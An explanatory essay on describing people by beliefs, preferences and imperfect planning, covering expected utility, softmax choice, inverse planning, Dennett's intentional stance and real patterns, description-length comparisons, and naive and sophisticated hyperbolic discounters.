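# Describing people by beliefs, preferences and imperfect planning

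## What does it mean to describe a person by beliefs, preferences and planning?

People ordinarily explain one another's actions by what they think and what they want. For example, we might say that a woman took an umbrella because she expected rain and dislikes getting wet. Economists, decision theorists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have turned this kind of explanation into mathematics. They write a person's beliefs as probabilities and preferences as numbers attached to outcomes, and they add a rule that turns the two into actions. The version at the core of economics makes strong assumptions. *Psychology and Economics* (DellaVigna, 2009) summarises it as assuming that individuals maximise a utility function, use the information available to them and process it appropriately. It also assumes that their preferences stay consistent over time and do not depend on how a choice is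 framed. Real people depart from these assumptions in familiar ways, so much of the work is deciding which assumptions to keep.

### One walk, three explanations

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café in the late afternoon, after it has closed. They use it to show how much the preferences an observer infers from an action depend on what the observer thinks the person knows. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours has to find another purpose for the trip, such as wanting a walk. If she may not have known them, the obvious explanation is that she wanted a drink and thought the café was open. One can add a third explanation, that she has gone there at five every working day for years and sets off without thinking about it.

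All three explanations fit the walk equally well, but they predict different behaviour the next day. Suppose a neighbour tells her the opening hours. If she walked because of a false belief, she will now go earlier or stay at home. If she wanted the exercise, the news will make no difference, but a walk through the park would suit her just as well, and heavy rain may keep her at home. If she acts from habit, she will probably set off again despite the news and the rain, and will stop only when the cue disappears, for instance during a week of work in another town.

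Outcome devaluation is a standard psychological test for habit. As *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes it, the experimenter makes an outcome less attractive, perhaps by letting people eat their fill of a food, and then checks whether they still act to get it. If cues alone trigger the action, it should continue unchanged. But the results can be hard to interpret. People who often eat popcorn at the cinema keep eating it when it is stale, which looks like habit. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* points out that these people may find a film outing incomplete without popcorn, in which case a goal explains the eating. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that in one earlier experiment, the participants who seemed insensitive to the outcome also rated the "devalued" reward as more appealing than other participants did, so they may still have wanted it.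 *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* also notes many studies in which actions did not become habitual even after long training. Habit is therefore a possible explanation of the café walk, but it needs separate evidence.

### The vocabulary

A *belief* is the probability a person assigns to a state of the world, accurate or not. The walker may be 80% confident that the café is open when its door is locked. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes or options. She may prefer a drink to an evening at home, and an evening at home to a wasted trip. If the ranking is consistent enough, a *utility function* can represent it by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. For sequences of choices, researchers usually use a *reward function*, which assigns utility to states and actions at each step. Each street she walks might have a small negative reward,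 and the drink a larger positive one.

A *policy* specifies what a person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. One observed walk shows only a small part of a policy. The three explanations all predict that walk but predict different behavior in other situations, so observing a second day can help to distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever connects what a person wants with what the person does. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. Formally, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A planner and a reward function that together yield a policy are a *decomposition* of that policy. The walker's false belief belongs to the planner, because the reward function covers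 only what she wants. The habit explanation requires an unusual planner that returns the same five o'clock walk for every reward function.

### From beliefs and preferences to action

The textbook planner weighs each possible outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, p(s) is the person's probability for s, and u(a, s) is the utility of what a brings about in that state. Suppose a drink at the café is worth 1 to the walker, a wasted trip −0.5 and staying at home 0. At 80% confidence that the café is open, going has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7, so she goes. Now take a second person who has no interest in coffee and values the outing itself at 0.7. The two arrive at the same number and the same action. Once both learn that the café is shut, the first person's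 value for going falls to −0.5, while the second person's stays at 0.7.

Nobody is so regular that the higher number wins every time. The usual allowance for this is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann or noisy rationality:

P(a) = exp(α × V(a)) / Σ exp(α × V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of option a, typically its expected utility, and the sum runs over all the available options b. The parameter α, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Franke and Degen show in *The softmax function* that with two options the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−αd)), where d is the difference in value. For values of 1 and 0 and an α of 2, the person chooses the better option about 88% of the time. At α = 0 both options are equally likely, and as α grows the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1.

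Choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so options worth 101 and 100 give the same 88%. But multiplying every value by ten makes the person choose the better option much more reliably, unless α is also divided by ten. An observer who sees only choices therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences acted on carelessly from mild preferences acted on carefully.

Softmax errors are random, and small mistakes are more common than serious ones. A *bias* is an error that repeatedly goes in the same direction, so random noise models it poorly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats each cigarette as an independent random error will soon find so many errors implausible and conclude that the person prefers to smoke.

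### What a representation theorem claims

The utilities in these examples were made up, and few people could report their own by introspection. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to infer a person's utilities from her preferences among lotteries. The textbook chapter *Preference* describes the procedure, which assigns 0 to the worse of two outcomes and 1 to the better. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the better outcome in the lottery over those two that the person finds exactly as good. If she is indifferent between a cup of tea for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of the better outcome and an 80% chance of the worse one, tea has a utility of 0.2.

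The procedure works only for preferences that meet five conditions, the axioms:

- Completeness: she can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it would still settle every comparison.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing does not reverse their order.
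- Reduction: she cares about the final chance of each prize, and is indifferent to how many draws lead up to it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy all five conditions ranks lotteries as if maximising expected utility. They also proved that the utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, the two ways in which the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. For choices where nobody supplies the odds, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 derived the person's probabilities as well as their utilities from their preferences. However, a different form of model can fit the same preferences with different beliefs and utilities.

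The words "as if" mean that the theorems describe the pattern of a person's preferences and leave open what goes on in the person's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the derived functions need not represent anyone's actual beliefs and desires, but hold that such beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of preferences that fit so neatly. Choices also don't always reveal preferences. In an example from *Preference*, a person takes an apple over a real banana because they think the banana is wax, so an observer learns nothing about how they rank apples and bananas.

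It can also be hard to tell whether someone has broken an axiom. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, and so violate transitivity, if staying home is the same outcome in both comparisons, but not if staying home after refusing the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying home after refusing Rome. Maurice's reasons make that distinction sensible. But if an observer could split outcomes this finely in every case, any choices could be made consistent, and the theory would be uninformative. Some rule has to limit which differences count, and Buchak sets out several rival rules.

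### Four assumptions in one

The rational-agent assumption has four parts, and a model of a person can keep or drop each of them separately. Buchak proposes that being consistent means having consistent desires, consistent beliefs, and a consistent link from both to choice. She points out that weaker sets of axioms can secure some of these without the others. Economists often also require that the beliefs be true, which consistency does not guarantee.

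| Part | What it requires | A familiar failing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | One ranking of outcomes, free of circles and stable over time | Preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then taking the $100 when day 30 comes |
| Coherent belief updating | Probabilities that add up and move with the evidence as probability theory prescribes | Thinking that red is "due" at roulette after a run of black |
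| Accurate beliefs | Probabilities that match the world | Taking a useless drug in the belief that it works |
| Optimal planning | The best available plan, given the person's beliefs and preferences | Missing a cheaper fare because it was on the second page of results |

The delayed payment example comes from Evans and colleagues, and the drug example comes from Steinhardt and Evans. The roulette player and the inattentive traveller illustrate two entries in DellaVigna's survey, the "law of small numbers" and limited attention. He sorts departures from the standard model into nonstandard preferences, nonstandard beliefs and nonstandard decision making, so his "nonstandard beliefs" heading covers both of the middle rows.

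Those two rows describe different things. Suppose the walker checked the café's hours last week and the owner changed them this morning. She is wrong about the hours even though she updated her beliefs correctly and planned well. Evans and colleagues build agents like her, which may start with false beliefs but revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability in light of evidence. Failures in the last row fall under what Herbert Simon called bounded rationality.

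Placing a real failing in the table takes some interpretation. The person who takes the useless drug may believe it works, but Steinhardt and Evans note that they may instead have picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects. If they want the side effects, there is no failing to classify.

### Predicting, advising and interpreting

How much a departure from rationality matters depends on what someone is using the theory for. Buchak distinguishes between using it to advise people (normative), to predict them (descriptive), and to work out what they believe and want (interpretive). In her example, a man generally carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, but one day he leaves it at home although he is almost certain of rain. An adviser tells him that, by his own standards, he should have taken it. A forecaster checks whether he does this often and, if so, includes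 the lapse in the model. An interpreter looks for the consistent set of preferences closest to his actual ones and concludes that he finds umbrellas a moderate nuisance, dislikes getting wet rather more, and made one mistake.

Expected utility therefore plays a different role for advisers, interpreters and forecasters. Advisers treat it as a standard that people can fail to meet. Interpreters assume that people roughly meet it, since otherwise their behaviour would reveal no beliefs or desires. Forecasters do not need that assumption, and Buchak observes that descriptive theorists have largely abandoned expected utility for models that fit better. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. In Evans and colleagues' smoker example, a model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

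### Inverse planning

Interpretation has a formal version. A planning model runs from beliefs and preferences to actions, and *inverse planning* runs the same model backwards, from the actions someone has observed to the beliefs and preferences that probably produced them. Researchers in machine learning call it inverse reinforcement learning. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or finished an errand such as posting a letter, or she may just be erratic. To weigh such possibilities they use Bayes' rule:

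P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right comes from a softmax planner and is how likely someone pursuing that goal would be to take these actions. The second is how plausible the goal was before we observed the actions.

In the café example, with the utilities above and an α of 2, the rule gives both the thirsty walker and the lover of walks about an 80% chance of setting out on the first day, so the first walk gives an observer no reason to favour either explanation. After the neighbour's news, the chance is still 80% for the lover of walks but falls to about 27% for the thirsty walker. If she sets out again, the odds shift by a factor of three towards a love of walking, and if she stays in, they shift by a factor of nearly four towards the false belief.

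Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason about others this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated the goal that the gap led to more directly as less likely, as inverse planning predicts. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with a model in which goals occasionally change, and at 0.82 with a model in which the goal is fixed. But a crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, so most of the displays could barely distinguish inverse planning from this much simpler rule. The stronger evidence comes from trials where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In those trials, participants used the whole path, and the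 crude rule failed to match their ratings.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, because the dots had no actual goals to infer. Baker and colleagues also gave each agent full knowledge of its maze, so the tested models did not represent beliefs separately from the facts. An observer who applied such a model to the café would assume that the walker knew the opening hours, and could explain her trip only by noise or by a wish for something other than a drink.

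## Why can such a description be much shorter than a record of behaviour?

In the café example, an observer can predict the woman's behaviour from a few numbers: her utilities for a few outcomes, her confidence that the café is open, and a value for α. If her confidence changes, the observer can still use the same utilities to predict what she will do next. A list of her policy would need an entry for every rumour about the opening hours, every kind of weather and every other situation she might meet. A description of her beliefs and preferences is shorter because an observer can work out each entry from them as needed.

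### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its designer intended. This is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

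Dennett offers rules of thumb for attributing beliefs, desires and rationality. An observer should assume that a person believes the truths that her experience has made available and that matter to her interests, and that she has the usual basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. The observer should start by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and lower that estimate as the evidence requires.

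The intentional stance can capture regularities that observers could miss even if they predicted every physical movement. Dennett argues this in response to a version of an objection from Robert Nozick, that only observers who know too little physics need the stance. Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. If the Martians do not see what all these movements have in common, they have missed a regularity in the world.

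Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks the caller, whom she calls "dear", to bring a bottle of wine when coming home with the boss within the hour. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The Earthling could make the prediction without knowing about the braking.

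Assuming that a chess player wants to win reduces a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen serious candidates. Attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern adds no predictive power, so Dennett rules it out. Saying that the lectern "believes" it stands at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there correctly predicts that it will not move, but we already knew that and chose its beliefs to fit.

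Dennett concludes that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable in this way. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He calls this position *mild realism*. It is mild because, when someone is confused or self-deceived, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have.

### Patterns that shorten the record

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this idea more exact. He printed six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program produced them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars, and then adding different amounts of random noise. Sending any of them dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When there is little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer bits.

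On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than this dot-by-dot record, even if nobody ever finds that description. The pattern does not have to be perfect. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so describing the bars and listing the exceptions still takes fewer bits than the record. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that the full description is slightly longer than the record.

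The code has to work for any picture that might have come up, so naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter is not enough. There are 2^900 possible pictures, and their names would need 900 bits each. Similarly, "She behaved just like Anna" is a short message only if the listener already knows how Anna behaves.

Dennett's most extreme example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and all others turn off. That rule is enough to predict every later step perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangement of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. By one estimate, such a machine would need ten trillion cells. An observer who recognises the chess player can predict a later arrangement by looking for a good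 move, which is far easier than updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction may fail if the program plays badly or stray cells damage the machine.

The rule of the game in this example is already very short, so the intentional description saves bits only by leaving out the starting state of each cell. It also saves an enormous amount of calculation, which counting bits doesn't measure.

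### What a bias is worth in bits

The *description length* of some behaviour is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the behaviour given that model. Choosing the model with the smallest total is usually called minimum description length, and *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* connects this principle to Dennett's patterns.

Suppose a woman makes 100 choices between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. A plain record costs 100 bits, one for each choice. Now suppose that the rule "she takes the larger payment" is right 90 times. Someone who knows the rule needs only to learn where it fails. If it fails in a proportion e of cases, this costs, per choice,

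H(e) = −e × log₂(e) − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

For e = 0.1 this is 0.469 bits, or about 47 bits for all 100 choices. The rule therefore shortens the record if it takes fewer than 53 bits to state.

Suppose also that the smaller payment was available the same day in seven of the ten exceptions, and that she took it whenever it was available that soon. An observer can add a bias towards immediate rewards to the model. The model then predicts 97 choices correctly, and recording the remaining three exceptions takes about 19 bits. This saves 27.5 bits, so adding the bias shortens the full description if the bias takes fewer than 27.5 bits to state.

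That is a generous allowance. If sender and receiver share a list of 1,000 known biases, picking one takes about 10 bits, and specifying its strength to one part in a hundred takes about 7 more. The table uses 17 bits for each bias and 30 bits for the original rule. The last row adds a second bias that corrects only one more choice.

| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
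|---|---|---|---|
| Plain record | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Preference rule | 30 | 46.9 | 76.9 |
| Rule and one bias | 47 | 19.4 | 66.4 |
| Rule and two biases | 64 | 14.1 | 78.1 |

The purely rational model is the shortest to state, but it leaves a longer list of exceptions. The model with one irrationality is shortest when the model and its exceptions are counted together. Adding the irrationality shortens the description only because the woman's lapses have something in common. If her ten exceptions fell at random, no short clause would cover seven of them, and the observer would do best to treat them as noise.

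An observer could also keep the rational rule and explain each lapse separately, saying that she distrusted the person paying on one day and needed money for a taxi on another. Each story adds bits to the description, and seven stories will usually add more than one bias would. Dennett gives an extreme case, in which someone defends a failed interpretation by claiming that a woman thought her gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

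Added biases can go wrong in the same way. Ancient astronomers added small circles, called epicycles, to the paths of the planets so that they could keep explaining the sky by circular motion. An added bias is like an epicycle if stating it takes at least as many bits as it saves. The second bias in the table saves about 5 bits but takes 17 to state. A "bias" towards taking the smaller payment on the 43rd choice is worse, because it only moves an exception from one list to another.

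Whether adding a bias shortens the total description depends on how much data there is. Over 1,000 choices with the same error rates, the second bias would save 53 bits, well over the 17 needed to describe it. A small study can therefore have too little data to justify including a bias that the person really has.

Counting bits also doesn't show whether the extra clause describes a mistake. "She is biased towards immediate rewards" and "she likes being paid today" may be equally short, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't tell which is right even by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

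Not everyone who makes predictions wants the shortest total description. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each bet. Jones may make just as much money by betting more often.

### Weighing an agent against a mechanism

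The lectern and the chess player are easy cases. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a calculation for harder ones. They compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to achieve it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

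where M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all descriptions of that kind. A probability p corresponds to a code of −log₂(p) bits, so this is also a comparison of description lengths. Each bit by which the agent description is shorter doubles the odds in its favour.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which together have 24 possible combinations. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, but makes some proportion of wrong moves. The researchers chose the triangle's paths themselves. They report their scores in natural logarithms, which are converted to bits below. With four possible directions, a plain record takes 2 bits per step.

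| Path | Plain record | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Moving at random, 100 steps | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The agent description is the shortest for the detour even though the triangle took almost twice as long as necessary, so a system can plan badly and still be easiest to describe by its goal. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but only because the device description is slightly shorter than the agent description. Neither is shorter than the plain record, so by Dennett's test neither captures a pattern.

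On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. An agent description with a single fixed goal needs 133 bits, and the device description needs 93. When Orseau and colleagues allow the agent to change goals, its description shrinks to 44 bits. The agent description is shorter than the device description here only after dropping stable preferences, which are part of the rational-agent assumption. Baker and colleagues similarly found that human observers' judgements fitted a model with changing goals better than one with a fixed goal.

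These numbers make the agent description look somewhat shorter than it is, because they leave out the map of the grid, the list of four possible goals and the ability to plan. Counting everything creates a different difficulty. A program that turns goals into moves is itself a mechanism, so a device description never has to be longer than the agent description plus that program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time as well, but then the agent description must also be penalised for planning, or everything may start to look like an agent.

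They accept that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". For the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. They did not test the method on human behaviour or check whether its results match people's judgements.

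### Does the stance assume too much rationality?

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprinted essay on Dennett's earlier work, Stich (2011) objects that people are much less rational than the stance assumes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer the wrong change, she assumes that he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. But a perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and so could not be bad at sums. Anyone who takes the stance strictly therefore cannot use the customer's explanation. Stich adds that the psychology of reasoning errors would become incoherent.

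One possible defence is that evolution has made people close enough to rational. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one food may do well to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most of them are safe.

A better defence is to describe people as imperfect agents with specific limits on memory and reasoning, and to test which limits best predict their behaviour. Stich calls this the soft line and finds Dennett undecided about it. Stich quotes a passage in which Dennett compares allowing some human error to a chess rule that permits up to k illegal moves. In a later passage, Dennett accepts that people rely on learned generalisations about one another, but insists that these rest on a framework of ideal rationality.

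The description is shorter if it allows for imperfect planning. "He makes mistakes in subtraction" covers the boy's behaviour with many customers, whereas a description that assumed he was rational would need a new false belief or hidden motive for each one. The chess comparison is also unconvincing here, because the clause predicts particular errors rather than allowing any error at all, and it adds to the length of the description.

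Stich would abandon the ideal. He doubts that anyone knows whether a frog ought to believe, when a fly passes, that there is an insect to its right or merely that there is some food. He thinks people describe others by comparison with themselves, which is why familiar mistakes are easy to describe and bizarre ones are not. This is compatible with calculating description length, which requires a definite model of how the person gets from beliefs and preferences to actions, but not an ideal one. For two people who already know each other's habits, "like me, but worse at sums" may well be shorter than "rational, but bad at sums".

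### Does the pattern need a counterpart in the brain?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger form of realism. On his view, as Dennett reports it, beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain, like sentences in a language of thought. Human errors would then resemble the noise in the dot pictures, because they would come from interference with an otherwise clean process.

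Dennett replies with a second set of pictures. The program scattered black dots around five positions, more densely towards the centre of each. It repeatedly picked a small window at random and turned all its dots the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step in the program drew a bar. An observer can describe both sets as bars with exceptions, even though they were made differently. Dennett suggests that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way, because people have to put untidy states of mind into definite words.

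Dennett does not claim to have refuted Fodor. Ten years earlier, he had expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, because nobody could think of another way for a finite brain to handle so many different situations. But he treated this as a separate empirical question. Someone can doubt that the brain contains sentences and still accept that people are predictable from their beliefs and desires.

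This independence from the brain creates a problem. Stich discusses Dennett's science-fiction case in which some "people" turn out to be puppets that Martians control remotely. Their behaviour is as easy to compress as before, so they should still count as believers. Yet Dennett concedes that the discovery would upset ordinary convictions about them. Stich concludes that the concept of belief people use when they hold one another responsible includes some assumption about what goes on inside. If he is right, a compact description can predict someone's behaviour without being enough to justify blaming them.

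### Too many patterns

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues against the idea that compression separates real patterns from spurious ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder, so there are infinitely many ways to divide it into pattern and noise. Scientists use several of these divisions at once. Sea level is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because of uneven gravity. More complicated patterns follow the data more closely and leave less noise.

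The number of possible divisions is less of a problem than it seems, because few patterns have short descriptions. A hundred two-way choices can form 2^100 different patterns, but fewer than 2^50 descriptions are shorter than 50 bits, so at most one pattern in a thousand trillion can have one that short. Most of McAllister's patterns take as many bits to state as the record itself.

McAllister has a stronger argument against compression. Even if the pattern that best compresses the data has a real cause, an experimenter could change the surrounding conditions until a spurious pattern compressed the new data better, while the original cause continued to operate. For example, if the woman choosing between payments returned to a keyboard whose left key sticks, the shortest description of her new choices might be "left", although she still prefers the larger payment. McAllister also rejects successful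 prediction as a test, because a pattern that fails on new data is still present there with more noise, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary.

Description length does not need such a limit, since it ranks patterns by the total length of the description. If an observer combines both sessions, a single model with the woman's preference and the faulty key may be shorter than two separate descriptions. But McAllister would object that a preference for short descriptions belongs to the observer and cannot show which patterns correspond to structures in the world. He concludes that all patterns do, because something must have caused every component of the data. His objection to relying on length is largely right, since the shortest description of one set of choices may be very useful for predicting similar choices and still misidentify what produced them.

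James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to prevent this abundance of patterns by excluding any pattern if another real one describes the same data more concisely. McAllister replies that this condition would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. The oceanographers' several explanations of sea level support his view.

### Two interpreters, one person

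Dennett accepts that more than one pattern can be real, even when they conflict. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a compact account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree in outline and predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, but they differ on some important occasions. Brown might predict that she will kill herself when Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can treat his wrong prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

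Dennett agrees that a closer look at the moments just before Ella's death would have favoured Brown, but says that such details are visible only from the design or physical stance. Both interpreters had chosen to ignore them to make prediction easier. He also rejects the suggestion, which he finds in Donald Davidson's work, that rival interpretations are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Switching scales doesn't change the temperature being reported, whereas Brown's and Jones's interpretations lead them to place different bets.

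Two such accounts could easily give total descriptions of the same length in bits. Suppose each is right about 90 of Ella's 100 two-way choices, and they never fail on the same choice. If the accounts are equally long, so are their total descriptions, yet their predictions differ on 20 choices. A third observer could do better by using both. Whenever the accounts agree, they are both right, so the observer only needs to record what Ella chose in the 20 cases where they differ. That takes about 20 bits, compared with about 47 to record where a single account fails, so adding the second account is worthwhile if it takes fewer than about 27 bits to state. The combined model predicts Ella better and shows where her behaviour is hard to predict, but it does not determine which account gives her actual beliefs.

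It is unclear how often this happens with real people. In 1981, Dennett called radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being "practically negligible". He compared the problem to breaking a code, where a longer message leaves less chance of finding two unrelated solutions. By 1991 he thought further evidence would not always break such a tie. Both views can be true if ties are rare, but he had only the invented case of Ella to judge by. He did not think that any interpretation would do, because a bad one soon needs many excuses to explain the person's behaviour, as in the example of the woman with the foil-wrapped chocolates.

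## How are false beliefs and temptation built into a model of a person?

A model of a person who is "biased towards immediate rewards" predicts little unless it includes how strong the bias is, how it changes with delay and whether the person expects it. Evans and colleagues include these details in a model of agents who can also have false beliefs. The agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and they may set off for one restaurant but be tempted into another on the way.

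### An agent that plans a whole walk

The simplest agent in the model knows all the facts and never gives in to temptation. At each corner she chooses by softmax, so the probability of a move is proportional to exp(α × EU). Because each move affects where she can go next, its expected utility has to include the rest of the walk:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here U(s, a) is the utility she gets immediately from taking action a in state s. The second term is the average value of what follows, taken over the states s′ she might reach and the actions a′ she might take there. So to decide whether to turn left, she has to predict her own choice at the next corner, which depends on her choice at the corner after that.

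Evans and colleagues treat the randomness in softmax as error, but economists interpret the same formula differently. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the economic version assumes people always take the best option. Each option's value includes a passing taste that only the person can observe, such as a sudden craving for noodles. If these tastes follow an extreme value distribution, the person's choices look exactly like softmax to an outside observer, and α is 1 divided by the scale of the hidden tastes.

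### Hyperbolic discounting

Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the tempted agent values an outcome d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full utility, where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1, delaying an outcome by one step halves its value if it was available now, but reduces it by only a ninth if it was already seven steps away. She can therefore prefer the larger, later of two distant payments and then switch to the smaller one when it becomes available.

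The same reversal can happen on a walk. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to a woman and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 14. The donut shop is two steps away. The café is four steps away if she walks past the shop, or five if she takes a detour that avoids it. Her k is 1.

| Where she is | Value of the donut | Value of the café, past the shop |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/3 = 2 | 14/5 = 2.8 |
| One step from the shop | 6/2 = 3 | 14/4 = 3.5 |
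| At the shop door | 6/1 = 6 | 14/3 = 4.67 |

She prefers the café when she sets out and still prefers it one step from the shop, but at the door she would rather have the donut.

*Exponential discounting*, the usual assumption in economics, multiplies an outcome's value by the same fraction γ for every step of delay. The café would then be worth 14γ²/6 times as much as the donut wherever she stood on the way to the shop, so her preference would never reverse. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees this.

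### Naive and Sophisticated agents

The woman's route depends on both her discount curve and what she expects to do at the shop door. A *Naive* agent assumes that her later self will value everything as she does now. At the start, she values the café at 2.8 and the donut at 2, so she expects to walk past the shop. She takes the shorter route and ends up eating a donut.

A *Sophisticated* agent has the same utilities and k, but she predicts her later choices correctly. She knows that at the door the donut will be worth 6 and the café only 4.67. She therefore expects the route past the shop to end with a donut, which is worth 2 from where she stands. The detour leads to the café and is worth 14/6 = 2.33, so she takes it.

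In the formula, the two agents differ by one number. With discounting, expected utility becomes

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Both agents set the delay d to 0 when they choose. When the Naive agent predicts her next action a′, she uses a delay of d + 1, as if she would still be looking at the donut from a distance. The Sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0 for the same prediction, because she will be at the donut by then.

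These patterns appear only within a limited range of utilities. If the donut is worth 6 and k is 1, the Naive agent sets out for the café and then stops at the shop only if the café is worth between 10 and 18. The Sophisticated agent takes the detour if the café is worth between 12 and 18. Below 12 she heads for the donut on purpose, and above 18 both agents can walk past the shop without stopping.

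Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* agent, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. The resolute agent joins and exercises, the Naive agent joins and goes home, and the Sophisticated agent never joins. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three best describes people.

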